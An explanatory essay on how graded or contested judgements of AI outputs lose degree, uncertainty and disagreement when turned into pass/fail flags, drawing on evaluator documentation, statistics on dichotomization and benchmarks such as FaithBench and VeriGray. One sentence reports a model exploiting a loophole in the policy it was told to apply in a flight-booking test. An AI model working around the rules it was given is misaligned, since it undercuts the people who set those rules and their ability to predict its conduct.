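# What Is Lost When Graded or Contested Judgements of AI Outputs Become Pass/Fail Flags

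## How a judgement about a model's output becomes a pass or a fail

Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, evaluate them to find out whether their output is good. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. Some grading is easy to automate, such as checking whether a computer program passes its tests. Prose is harder to grade because a person (a rater) or another language model (a judge) has to decide whether an answer contains invented claims, addresses the question, follows its instructions and treats people and viewpoints fairly. These judgements often come in degrees, and raters are often unsure or disagree with one another, but many evaluation systems keep and report only a pass or a fail.

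### From one answer to a release decision

Suppose a store's assistant answers shoppers' questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant passages from the store's documents and a model writes an answer from them. A shopper asks about returns. The passage, which comes from a sample in Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, allows returns within 30 days, with the original receipt, for a full refund. The assistant answers that the shopper has 30 days and needs the receipt, but adds that the money will arrive within five working days, a timeframe that none of the documents mention.

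A judge model now reads the question, the passage and the answer, and rates from 1 to 5 how well the passage supports the answer. Suppose it gives a 4 because the passage supports most of the answer. That number is the score, a grade for one output on one property. The store's engineers have set the threshold, or cut-off, at 3, and answers at or above it pass, so this one does. "Pass" is the flag, the two-valued result that the system stores or reports. Binarization is the step that turned the 4 into a flag. If 184 of 200 test answers pass, the pass rate is 92%. If the company releases any version with a pass rate above 90%, it releases this one, including the answer with the five-day promise.

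If the store actually takes three weeks to pay, the flag was a miss, a bad output that passed. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, an acceptable output that failed. The base rate is the share of outputs that really have the problem. The fail rate can differ from it because misses lower the fail rate and false alarms raise it.

Commercial evaluation tools turn a score into a pass or a fail by applying a threshold. Microsoft's evaluators for relevance and for groundedness (how well the source documents support an answer) give scores from 1 to 5, with a default pass mark of 3. They return the score, the threshold and a written reason along with the flag.

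The errors allowed by a pass mark of 3 depend on how the grades are worded. *AraHalluEval* (2025), a framework for testing Arabic-language models, grades summaries from 1 (completely unfaithful) to 5 (fully faithful). A "mostly faithful" summary gets every major fact right, while a "partially faithful" one has "notable omissions or distortions that affect meaning". The order of the labels suggests that "partially faithful" is the middle grade. If so, a summary with those errors would pass at 3.

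A hospital in Taiwan followed the same steps with real documents. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns nurses' speech into structured notes, and tested it on 327 recordings. OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote and judged the notes. To judge a note, it split the note into separate claims and checked each one against a reference transcript of what the nurse had said. The note's score was the share of its claims that the transcript supported. A strict rule flagged any note scoring below 1.00, and a relaxed rule flagged any note scoring below 0.95. A note with one unsupported claim out of 25 scores 0.96, so it fails the strict rule and passes the relaxed one.

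The averages and the flags ranked the system's two versions differently. When the model worked from human transcripts, an average of 2.35% of a note's content lacked support, and 28 notes (8.56%) contained at least one hallucination. When it worked from the hospital's tuned speech recogniser, the average was slightly worse, at 2.51%, but the count was slightly better, at 26 notes (7.95%). The confidence intervals overlap so heavily that neither difference means much. The recogniser version had fewer flagged notes, but they contained more unsupported content on average, roughly 32% against 27% when the overall averages are spread over the flagged notes alone. The hospital put the system into use with a nurse checking every note before upload, so in practice the flags did not decide whether a note was uploaded.

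Most products have several properties to check, and combining the results into a single pass or fail reduces the judgement further. Anthropic describes two ways to combine them. One requires the combined score to reach a threshold, so a very relevant answer can make up for weak support. The other requires a pass from every grader, which rules out that kind of compensation.

### The four properties

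Hallucination has two common definitions, and they can produce opposite flags for the same answer. Under the first, which *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) calls faithfulness, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under the second, factual correctness, it counts as one only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. A correct answer that adds a true detail the reference does not support therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness.

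Choosing between faithfulness and correctness as the criterion can greatly change how well a judge model agrees with people. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared the labels with those of several judge models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On answers that had not been cut short, GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 with a prompt about faithfulness and 0.79 with a prompt about correctness, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.80 and 0.81. For an assistant that answers from documents, faithfulness is usually the better criterion, and the five-day refund answer fails it even if the store does pay that fast.

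Borderline cases remain under either definition. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) gives the example of a news article about "this year's shortlist" for the Booker Prize, which mentions that it is the prize's 46th year. A summary calls it the 2014 prize. Readers who know when the prize began can work out the year, but the article alone doesn't contain enough information to do so.

Evaluators also need a rule for answers that are mostly right but wrong in a detail. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris, founded in 1887". Valjakka and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the date is false. Under the rules of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, raters label an otherwise sound answer "no hallucination" even if it contains partly inaccurate information, and they write down the faulty words. On a plain reading of those rules, the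 Paris answer would pass.

Relevance is how well an answer addresses the question. Microsoft's version also includes accuracy and completeness, so a low score may have more than one cause. In a borderline case, a shopper asks whether she can return a gift without a receipt, and the assistant recites the general 30-day rule. The reply is true and on topic but doesn't tell her whether she needs a receipt.

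Instruction adherence is whether the output follows the user's or developer's instructions. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, which covers systems that carry out tasks over many steps, describes it as following "the rules and constraints in its instructions". If an assistant told to reply in one sentence adds "Have a nice day", raters could reasonably disagree about whether it followed the instruction. In a harder case, reported by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy it had to apply in a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic says it found the customer a better solution.

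Bias is unfair or slanted treatment of a person, a group or a viewpoint. It is the hardest of the four to define, and developers tend to measure something narrower. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives an operational definition for politics that, according to The Decoder, covers five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, reinforcing the user's stance, voicing political opinions as the model's own, favouring one side of an ambiguous topic, and refusing political questions without good reason. A grader model scores replies from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased). In a test question about why the United States spends money on "endless wars" instead of healthcare or education, a reply that openly agreed with the criticism scored 0.67. That reply would fail with a cut-off of 0.5 but pass with one of 0.7.

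### Degree, uncertainty and disagreement

A pass/fail flag can leave out how bad a problem is, how likely it is to exist, and who thinks it exists. These are separate losses, though people confuse them.

Degree is how bad the problem is. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, observes that a wrong publication date and an invented court ruling each count as one error in an error rate. Wang had judge models score the answers of 21 language models from 0 (correct) to 4 (outright fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but the number of errors fell more slowly with increasing severity for DeepSeek.

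Medical studies show how little a hallucination rate reveals about harm. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models. Of the 500 answers, 449 contained a hallucination and 65 contained something that could alter treatment, or about one flagged answer in seven. The commonest fault was a citation that the researchers could not verify, which gets in a clinician's way without changing what happens to the patient. (Nearly half the questions deliberately named something that does not exist, so these rates say little about ordinary use, and the researchers drew the severity tiers themselves.)

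Other evaluations found a much larger share of serious errors. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations at a Japanese hospital, 10 of them major, meaning they affected diagnosis or management. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes. Only 1.47% were hallucinated, but 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or management. The definitions differ and 19 is a small number, but the serious share still varies too much, from one in seven to about one in two, to guess severity from the error rate.

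Uncertainty is about how likely it is that the problem exists. Allaf and Ozcan checked citations against two databases, and each check ended in one of three ways: the database returned a record, the search finished and found nothing, or the request failed and gave no information. Treating every unconfirmed citation as a hallucination flags 449 answers, while counting only completed searches flags 371. The other 78 answers are flagged because a request failed. Anthropic recommends letting a judge return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, which at least keeps such cases separate from the confirmed ones.

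Disagreement is a matter of who thinks the output is bad. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter. When three raters fail an answer and two pass it, the usual practice is to keep the majority's "fail", which is a hard label. A soft label keeps the whole distribution, 60% fail and 40% pass. (Some of the spread disappears even earlier, under forced choice, where a rater must pick exactly one answer even if several belong to the response set, the answers that rater finds reasonable.)

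Judge models disagree too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares grades from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 250 political prompts. The grades differed most on answers from Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but never engaged with the request. The two judges were measuring even-handedness differently, so they could disagree even if both graded with high confidence.

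A plain "fail" would look the same for three different problems in a hospital discharge summary. The first is an obvious but harmless error, such as putting the patient on ward 4B when the record has 4C. The second is a penicillin allergy listed on the basis of an ambiguous abbreviation in the notes. This may be a grave error or no error at all, and every rater will be equally unsure. The third is a description of the patient as comfortable when the record has pain at 3 out of 10. One nurse is sure that this is a fair paraphrase and another is sure that it isn't, although they agree on every fact.

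Agreement among raters does not prove that a case is clear. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* revisits labels from an earlier dataset, FaithBench. In one article, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. Every original annotator marked the summary as an unwanted hallucination. In the later reading, the case is questionable because the label depends on whose airspace "its" refers to. A soft label would not have shown this ambiguity, because all the annotators voted the same way.

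### Asking for a yes or no, and cutting a score

An evaluator can produce a flag by asking for a grade and applying a threshold afterwards, or by asking a yes/no question from the start. Microsoft offers both for groundedness. Its Groundedness evaluator gives the 1-to-5 score described above, while Groundedness Pro returns only true or false. According to Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, Groundedness Pro returns true only if the source supports all of the content. The refund answer, which scored 4, passes the first evaluator and should fail the second. Engineers who kept the scores can later raise the threshold to 5 and see which answers no longer pass. With a yes/no question, the threshold depends on the wording or the rater's judgement, so changing it means asking again.

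Some yes/no questions, such as whether a software test passes, lose very little because what they ask about has only two states. For evaluation tasks in general, Anthropic's standard is that two experts working independently should reach the same pass/fail verdict, and it advises rewriting any task that falls short. Rewriting helps when the instructions were vague, but a comprehensive report and a nearly comprehensive one will still differ only in degree.

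Turning a score into a pass or fail also requires deciding whether a score exactly at the threshold passes. An example in OpenAI's *Graders*, documentation for a feature the company is retiring, awards 1 for an exact match with a reference answer, 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 otherwise. The pass threshold is 0.5, so every answer with the middle grade falls exactly on it. Mistakes about the boundary can penalise models for following instructions. Anthropic recounts that the evaluator METR found tasks in its own benchmark that told models to reach a stated score, while the grading required them to exceed it.

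One practical argument for keeping only the flag is stability. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, warns in a guide that a judge's 1-to-5 score can drift by a point between runs at the extremes, so the guide uses 1.0 for a pass and 0.0 for a fail. This hides a drift from 5 to 4, but a drift across the pass mark, say from 3 to 2, would still flip the flag.

It is also possible to ask for both. The judges in Valjakka and colleagues' experiments returned a yes/no label together with a confidence between 0 and 1. Such numbers are most useful when they are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of all outputs scored 0.7, about 70% have the problem. Suppose a calibrated judge gives ten answers these probabilities of containing an unsupported claim:

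0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.80, 0.90

Higher scores are now worse, so an answer fails when its score reaches the threshold. Two of the ten answers fail at a threshold of 0.5, and six fail at 0.4.

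## What information a single cut-off discards

A cut-off changes the distances between scores. On the store's 1-to-5 scale, with a pass mark of 3, a 3 and a 5 get the same flag, and so do a 1 and a 2. A 2 and a 3 are only one grade apart but get opposite flags, just as a 1 and a 5 do. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) describes both distortions in psychology, where researchers often divide people into "high" and "low" scorers. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) describes them in medicine, where patients just either side of a cut-off come out as "very different rather than very similar".

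The same thing happens to whole systems. Suppose three versions of the store's assistant each answer ten test questions:

| System | Grades | Mean | Pass rate at cut-off 3 | Pass rate at cut-off 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight 3s, two 2s | 2.8 | 80% | 0% |
| B | eight 5s, two 1s | 4.2 | 80% | 80% |
| C | six 5s, four 2s | 3.8 | 60% | 60% |

Systems A and B both pass 80% of their answers at a cut-off of 3, though A's best answers barely pass and most of B's are perfect. Testing more answers at that cut-off would not separate them if the grades kept the same proportions. A beats C at a cut-off of 3 but loses to it at 4, so a team choosing between A and C would pick a different system depending on the cut-off.

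The mean can hide bad answers. B has the highest mean even though it gave the two worst answers in the test. A count of the answers at each grade would show both facts.

Pass rates and averages have moved in opposite directions on New York school tests. Education Week (2008) compared seventh-grade maths results in the Bronx and neighbouring Westchester County. In one year, the gap in the share of "proficient" students narrowed by 5 percentage points, while the gap in average scores grew from 28 points to 30. The average Bronx student slipped from the 23rd percentile of Westchester's scores to the 21st. Another Education Week (2008) post reported that the average eighth-grade score on the state's English test rose while the share of proficient students fell by 0.9 points.

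These reversals happen because only scores that cross the cut-off change the pass rate. Suppose two groups' scores are normally distributed, and 50% of the first group and 90% of the second pass. If everyone improves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the first group's pass rate rises by 4.0 points and the second's by only 1.6. The gap in pass rates shrinks by more than two points, though neither group has gained on the other. Scores can also move without changing any flags, as Cole (2026) shows for judge models in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*.

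### The size of the loss

Statisticians call binarization "dichotomization", and they have a formula for its cost when scores follow a normal curve. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the store's groundedness scores predict how satisfied shoppers are. The correlation between the two, r, is 0 if there is no straight-line relationship and 1 if it is perfect. If the evaluator replaces each score with a flag, the correlation shrinks to

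r(flag) = r × h / √(pq)

where p and q are the shares of outputs on each side of the cut-off, and h is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, derived this factor, and MacCallum and colleagues use it too.

When scores are measured in standard deviations, the covariance between a score and its 0-or-1 flag is h. Satisfaction, also measured in standard deviations, rises by r on average for each unit of score, so its covariance with the flag is r × h. Dividing this by the flag's standard deviation, √(pq), gives the correlation in the formula, r × h / √(pq).

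At a median split, where half the outputs fall on each side, h is 0.399 and √(pq) is 0.5, so the factor is 0.798. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so the flag keeps 0.798², or 64%, of the shared variance. AI products often have much higher pass rates. With 90% of outputs on one side, h is 0.1755 and √(pq) is 0.3, so the factor falls to 0.585 and the flag keeps only 34% of the shared variance.

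For small effects, the number of outputs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the shared variance kept, so a flag that keeps half of it needs twice as many outputs:

| Share passing | Factor | Shared variance kept | Flags needed to match 100 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 64% | 157 |
| 69% | 0.762 | 58% | 172 |
| 84% | 0.662 | 44% | 228 |
| 90% | 0.585 | 34% | 292 |

For example, an evaluator needs about 780 scored outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level. If the scores are converted to pass/fail flags, the number rises to about 1,230 at a median split and 2,290 at a 90% pass rate. Cohen's own example uses a stronger correlation, 0.30, and the number rises from 84 cases to 133 at a median split.

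Flags also make it harder to compare two systems. A paper on clinical trials, *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, considers two groups of patients whose average scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations. Comparing the averages takes 526 patients per group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing pass rates takes about 60% more patients, even with the threshold in the best place, midway between the two averages. Under the same model, comparing the pass rates of two AI systems that pass about 88% and 92% of the time would take roughly 1,540 outputs per system.

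These figures assume a fine-grained, normally distributed score. Cohen estimated that the factors could be 1% to 15% higher in real data. In Altman and Royston's example from liver disease, a statistical model explained 31% more of the variability with the full range of bilirubin levels than with a median split. That gain is substantial, but smaller than the 57% that the formula would give for bilirubin alone.

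A 1-to-5 grade has already lost some detail, so converting it to pass/fail discards less information than converting a continuous score. If the underlying scores are normally distributed and all five grades are equally common, the grades keep about 90% of the shared variance. A flag that passes the top three grades keeps 62%, so the evaluator needs about 44% more outputs than with the grades.

Most of the loss comes from using only two groups. Under the same assumptions, three equal groups keep 79% of the shared variance and four keep 86%. Altman and Royston likewise say the loss with four or five groups "can be quite small". In *Beyond the median split*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends three groups to researchers who want a simple comparison of high and low, though he considers the uncut variable even more efficient.

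### Missed effects and false ones

MacCallum and colleagues demonstrated the loss with simulated data. They drew 50 cases from a population in which two measures correlated at 0.40. In the sample the correlation was 0.30, with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up 3% of the time if there were no relationship. After they split one measure at its median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the p-value rose to 0.15, which is not statistically significant. Splitting both measures reduced the correlation to 0.06.

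That sample was slightly unlucky, but the expected loss is also large. With 50 cases from this population, a test has an 84% chance of detecting the relationship from the full scores. The chance falls to 63% if one measure is split and to 45% if both are.

In small samples, splitting scores at a cut-off can also raise a correlation by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.10, and the split raised the correlation in 4,126 of them. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 300 cases per sample, it did so in 434 samples. An evaluator who keeps flags because they gave a stronger correlation in one small test may be relying on chance.

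Splitting two related measures can make one appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Suppose groundedness affects shoppers' satisfaction and relevance has no effect of its own, but grounded answers also tend to be relevant. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 100 cases with this structure and a correlation of 0.50 between the two predictors. An analysis of the full scores correctly estimated the second predictor's effect as zero. After a median split of both predictors, the second one had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02), and the share of variance explained fell from 50% to 40%.

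The false effect comes from differences that the first flag leaves out. Answers that pass on groundedness still range from adequate to excellent, and the excellent ones are more likely to pass on relevance too. The analysis therefore attributes the effect of these differences in groundedness to the relevance flag. More data makes the error more convincing, because the bias stays the same while the p-value shrinks.

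In a note that appears in Gelman's blog post *Gary McClelland agrees with me*, McClelland calculated the bias that median splits cause when two normally distributed predictors have a correlation of 0.50. Each predictor's estimated effect becomes a mixture of five parts its own true effect and one part the other's. In the store's case, relevance would appear to matter a fifth as much as groundedness, and engineers might spend months improving relevance without making shoppers any happier.

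### When a cut loses little

A cut-off can do little harm, or even help, if the property has only two values. A court ruling cited in an answer either exists or doesn't. If a grader scores one invented ruling 0.8 and another 0.9, the difference may be only noise, which a flag removes.

The benefit depends on how well the scores separate the two groups. Suppose half of the cited rulings are invented, and the judge's scores for real and invented rulings form two normal curves of equal width. If their centres are four standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies 2.3% of the rulings, and the flag's correlation with the truth is 0.95, against 0.89 for the raw score. If the centres are only two standard deviations apart, the cut-off misclassifies 16%, and the flag's correlation is slightly lower than the score's (0.68 against 0.71). In both cases, a calibrated probability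 derived from the score would correlate with the truth at least as well as the flag.

MacCallum and colleagues accept such a cut only if statistical analysis of the scores supports the existence of two groups and shows where they divide. A median split would usually divide them in the wrong place, because it puts half the cases in each group. If 5% of the store's answers contain an invented claim, a median split would fail half of all answers, ten times as many as it should.

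Even when scores form clusters, a single cut-off discards useful information if differences within each cluster matter. A simulation in *Checking assumptions* (2026), a paper on sex and gender in health research, compared a continuous measure with the two-way label "male" or "female". When the two groups' distributions overlapped completely, using the label could reduce statistical power by more than half. The label performed as well as the continuous measure only when the groups' averages were more than four standard deviations apart and the measure was very strongly associated with the outcome.

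A strongly skewed distribution can justify a cut if many cases share the lowest or highest possible score. MacCallum and colleagues give the example of cigarettes smoked per day. Many people answer zero, so separating smokers from non-smokers reflects a real difference, although it discards how much the smokers smoke. Similarly, more than 90% of the Taiwanese nursing notes contained no unsupported claims. Flagging every note that has at least one is sensible, but it discards how much unsupported content each flagged note contains. For skewed data without many scores at the minimum or maximum, MacCallum and colleagues recommend transforming the scores instead of cutting them.

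A cut also loses little when the consequences change abruptly at the same point. If a form accepts at most 500 characters, a reply of 499 works and one of 501 doesn't, so the flag contains almost everything that matters. But someone who has only the flags can't check whether the consequences change that way. As Altman and Royston point out, any curve or bend in the relationship between a variable and its outcome is hidden when the data are split into two groups.

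### The defence of median splits

Many researchers defend splitting scores into two groups because the groups are easier to explain. Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues made this case for consumer research in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split* (2015) and used simulations to test the statistical objections. They varied the sample size and the correlations between two predictors and an outcome, then split one predictor at its median.

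When the predictors were uncorrelated, the split created no false effect for the other predictor. When their correlation was 0.50, the other predictor's estimated effect rose from 0.199 to 0.242. A second simulation combined a median split with a randomly assigned experimental condition. Random assignment keeps the two predictors roughly uncorrelated, and again no false effects appeared. Iacobucci and colleagues concluded that in such experiments a median split is as good as the continuous variable.

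Their results support the claim about false effects but not the claim that nothing is lost. Even with uncorrelated predictors, the estimated effect of the split variable fell from 0.300 to 0.240, as Cohen's formula predicts. Iacobucci and colleagues reply that researchers can collect larger samples, and that missed effects pose "no material risk to science" because null results don't get published. That argument doesn't fit AI evaluation well, because missing a real difference can lead a company to release the worse version. The correlation condition is also hard to meet when the predictors are quality scores for the same answers, since a bad answer often fails in several ways at once.

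McClelland, Lynch and colleagues, in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015), disputed the defence's arguments and reported technical errors in its simulations. Rucker, McShane and Preacher (2015) recommended keeping the full scores even where the defence's assumptions hold. Iacobucci and colleagues replied in *The median split* (2015) that splits are "perfectly acceptable" when the predictors are uncorrelated. The defence therefore applies only to a narrow set of cases, and even then it depends on whether the simplicity is worth the lost power.

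Researchers can still report a simple comparison without cutting the data before the analysis. In his note, McClelland suggests estimating the relationship from the full scores and then reporting the predicted difference between an average high scorer and an average low scorer. This gives readers the same kind of comparison with a smaller margin of error. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a 2026 medical review, similarly recommends the continuous response as the main scale for analysis and reserves pass/fail categories for thresholds with a clinical, biological or analytical justification.

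The scores behind a pass rate can be used to estimate it more precisely. *Analysis of responder-based endpoints* (Wason, McMenamin and Dodd, 2020) describes a method for doing this in clinical trials without changing the pass/fail definition. The gain in power is equivalent to enlarging the sample by more than 30%. The store could likewise report a single pass rate and use the 1-to-5 grades to estimate it more precisely, provided that its statistical model fits the distribution of the grades.

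## Hallucination, relevance and adherence measured with more than two grades

A pass rate depends on which side of the cut-off the borderline outputs fall, but pass/fail flags don't show how many outputs are borderline. When researchers used finer grades to count them for hallucination and relevance, they found enough to change error rates and how systems ranked.

### True claims that the source does not contain

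In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues built a test set, VeriGray, around cases like the Booker Prize summary, where a claim is true but the source document doesn't quite support it. Their main example is an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won his first green jacket in 1963 and his sixth in 1986. A model's summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. The claim is true, and a golf fan would accept it because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but a reader who knows nothing about golf couldn't infer the tournament from the jacket.

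VeriGray's annotators sort each sentence of a summary with a decision tree. They first ask whether the sentence states any fact at all. "Would you like to learn more?" doesn't, so it gets the label No-Fact. They compare every other sentence with the document:

- If the document implies the sentence, the sentence is faithful. It is Explicitly-Supported if each event, relation or state in it has an equivalent in the document, and Implicitly-Supported if the reader has to infer something.
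- If the document contradicts the sentence, the label is Contradicting.
- If the document does neither, the annotators search the web. A sentence that follows from the document together with outside knowledge is Out-Dependent, and one that still doesn't follow is Fabricated.

A sentence is Out-Dependent when the document alone does not imply it, but the document combined with outside knowledge does. The claim about Nicklaus fits this definition.

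The last label, Ambiguous, covers sentences with two readings that would get different labels. One summary describes a chemical plant that "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench. They kept its summaries by older models but not its labels, and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students with publications on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences, and a second annotator reviewed each label. They had to cite a reliable web page for an Out-Dependent label and evidence from the document for an unfaithful one. Five judge models then checked the sentences with clear-cut labels, and the annotators reviewed any label that a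 judge disagreed with. These checks should catch careless mistakes, but they don't measure how often two people working separately would choose the same label.

Across all the models, 74% of sentences were faithful, 15% were contradicting or fabricated, and 9% were Out-Dependent. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

A pass/fail label has to count the 9% of sentences marked Out-Dependent as either passes or failures, which makes the error rate 15% or 24%. The choice matters more for GPT-5, whose error rate is 6% if only unfaithful sentences fail and 22% if Out-Dependent and ambiguous ones fail too. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the largest share of these uncertain sentences, so a lenient rule lowers their error rates the most.

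The gap widens when a whole summary gets one flag. Ding and colleagues found that an unfaithful sentence barely changes the chance that the next one is unfaithful, so treating sentences as independent gives a fair approximation of the error rate for whole summaries. VeriGray's summaries average five sentences. At that length, about 27% of summaries would contain at least one error if 6% of sentences were unfaithful, and about 71% would if 22% were.

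Neither rule is right for every product. If a store's policy page says it closes on Thanksgiving and the assistant tells a shopper that it is closed on 26 November, the outside knowledge is helpful. But a doctor reading a summary of a patient's record may want only what the record contains. Users can choose which rule to apply if outside knowledge has a separate label, but a stored flag already applies the evaluator's choice.

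Finer labels can also help people decide which sentences to check. Ding and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, gave it relevant web pages, and accepted only the sentences it rated Explicitly-Supported. These made up more than 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of them were hallucinated, so people could concentrate on checking the rest. The test was somewhat easier than real use because annotators had already found the web pages. Even with this help, the judge missed many Out-Dependent sentences, usually by rating them faithful.

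### Benign and questionable hallucinations

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) has separate labels for borderline cases. It contains 660 summaries by ten models, focusing on articles where automatic hallucination detectors disagreed about the summaries. Eleven annotators marked the suspicious passages. A "benign" hallucination is clearly absent from the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. A passage is "questionable" if the judgement "may differ depending on whom you ask". Any other unsupported content is "unwanted". Each summary takes the worst label given to any of its passages.

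The models' error rates and ranks depend on which labels count as hallucinations:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (7th) |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% (7th) | 74% (7th) | 79% (5th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate is 15 points lower than Phi-3-mini's if only unwanted hallucinations count, but 5 points higher if all hallucinations do. In about a fifth of Claude's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. The rankings are uncertain because there are just over 60 summaries per model, and the rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose hard cases. The 20-point change in the gap is more reliable than the rankings because it compares the same summaries under different rules.

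Ding and colleagues criticise these labels as too subjective to apply consistently. Whether an addition is welcome depends on the reader, so "depending on whom you ask" gives annotators no test to apply. They also found cases where the vague labels had hidden a plain mistake. In the article about Nicklaus, various players made five holes-in-one in one day, which equalled a record. A summary claimed that one player, Camilo Villegas, had tied the record by scoring two. This claim is wrong, but two of FaithBench's four annotators called it questionable and one called it benign.

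Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators agreed poorly on the borderline labels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.75 for the two clear labels, "consistent" and "unwanted". Counting benign cases as consistent lowered it to 0.68, and adding "questionable" as a third category lowered it to 0.58. These scores came after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

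FaithBench's scale also mixes degree with uncertainty, because "benign" describes how much harm an addition does, while "questionable" describes how sure anyone can be that it is a hallucination. The scale ranks questionable as worse than benign, so a summary with one of each is labelled questionable, and the label doesn't show the benign addition.

VeriGray's definitions are sharper but still require judgement. They treat knowledge of the language as part of the document and knowledge of the world as external. These can be hard to separate, since for a golf fan "wearing a green jacket" is close to an idiom for winning the Masters. Whether an annotator labels a claim Out-Dependent or Fabricated also depends on how thoroughly they search.

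FaithBench's labels are unlikely to be mostly noise, because judges in later tests agree with them fairly well. In the original tests, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad summaries a judge catches and the share of good ones it passes, so guessing gives 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 79.5% for GPT-4o with a different prompting method and 84% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

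True additions also lead to false alarms in question answering. When Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 their faithfulness prompt, it flagged 381 of the 499 answers that their annotator had judged factually correct, compared with 76 under the correctness prompt. In another test, removing the extra details from answers cut the false-alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%. A middle grade for "true but not in the reference" would have separated many of these answers from the false ones, whichever rule the evaluator later applied.

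### Relevance in degrees

Search researchers encountered the limits of yes/no labels long before chatbots existed. Their work applies directly to systems like the store's assistant, which can answer well only if its search step finds the right passages.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the best-known tests of search systems. For its binary labels, TREC told assessors to judge a document relevant if any piece of it was relevant, however small. A long article with one passing mention of the topic therefore counted as much as a thorough account.

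Sormunen's *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC* (2002) measured how much this rule concealed by having documents for 38 TREC search topics regraded on a four-point scale. A marginally relevant document only points to the topic, a fairly relevant one adds information but leaves gaps, and a highly relevant one covers the topic exhaustively. About half of the documents the new assessors considered relevant were only marginally relevant.

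The fate of TREC's original "relevant" labels was more striking. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, give the breakdown for 2,772 of them:

| New grade | Share of documents that TREC had labelled relevant |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 25% |
| Marginally relevant | 36% |
| Fairly relevant | 26% |
| Highly relevant | 13% |

Only about one in eight was highly relevant. The new assessors agreed with the irrelevant labels much more often, judging 94% of the documents they checked from that group to be irrelevant. They were stricter than the old assessors, so part of the 25% reflects a difference between people rather than a flaw in binary labels. A yes/no label cannot record the spread across the other three grades.

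Järvelin and Kekäläinen developed a way to score search results that uses these grades. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) rests on two ideas: a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and a document is worth less the further down the list it appears, because fewer people will read that far. For a list of n documents, the version with a base-2 logarithm is

DCG = G₁ + G₂/log₂ 2 + G₃/log₂ 3 + … + Gₙ/log₂ n

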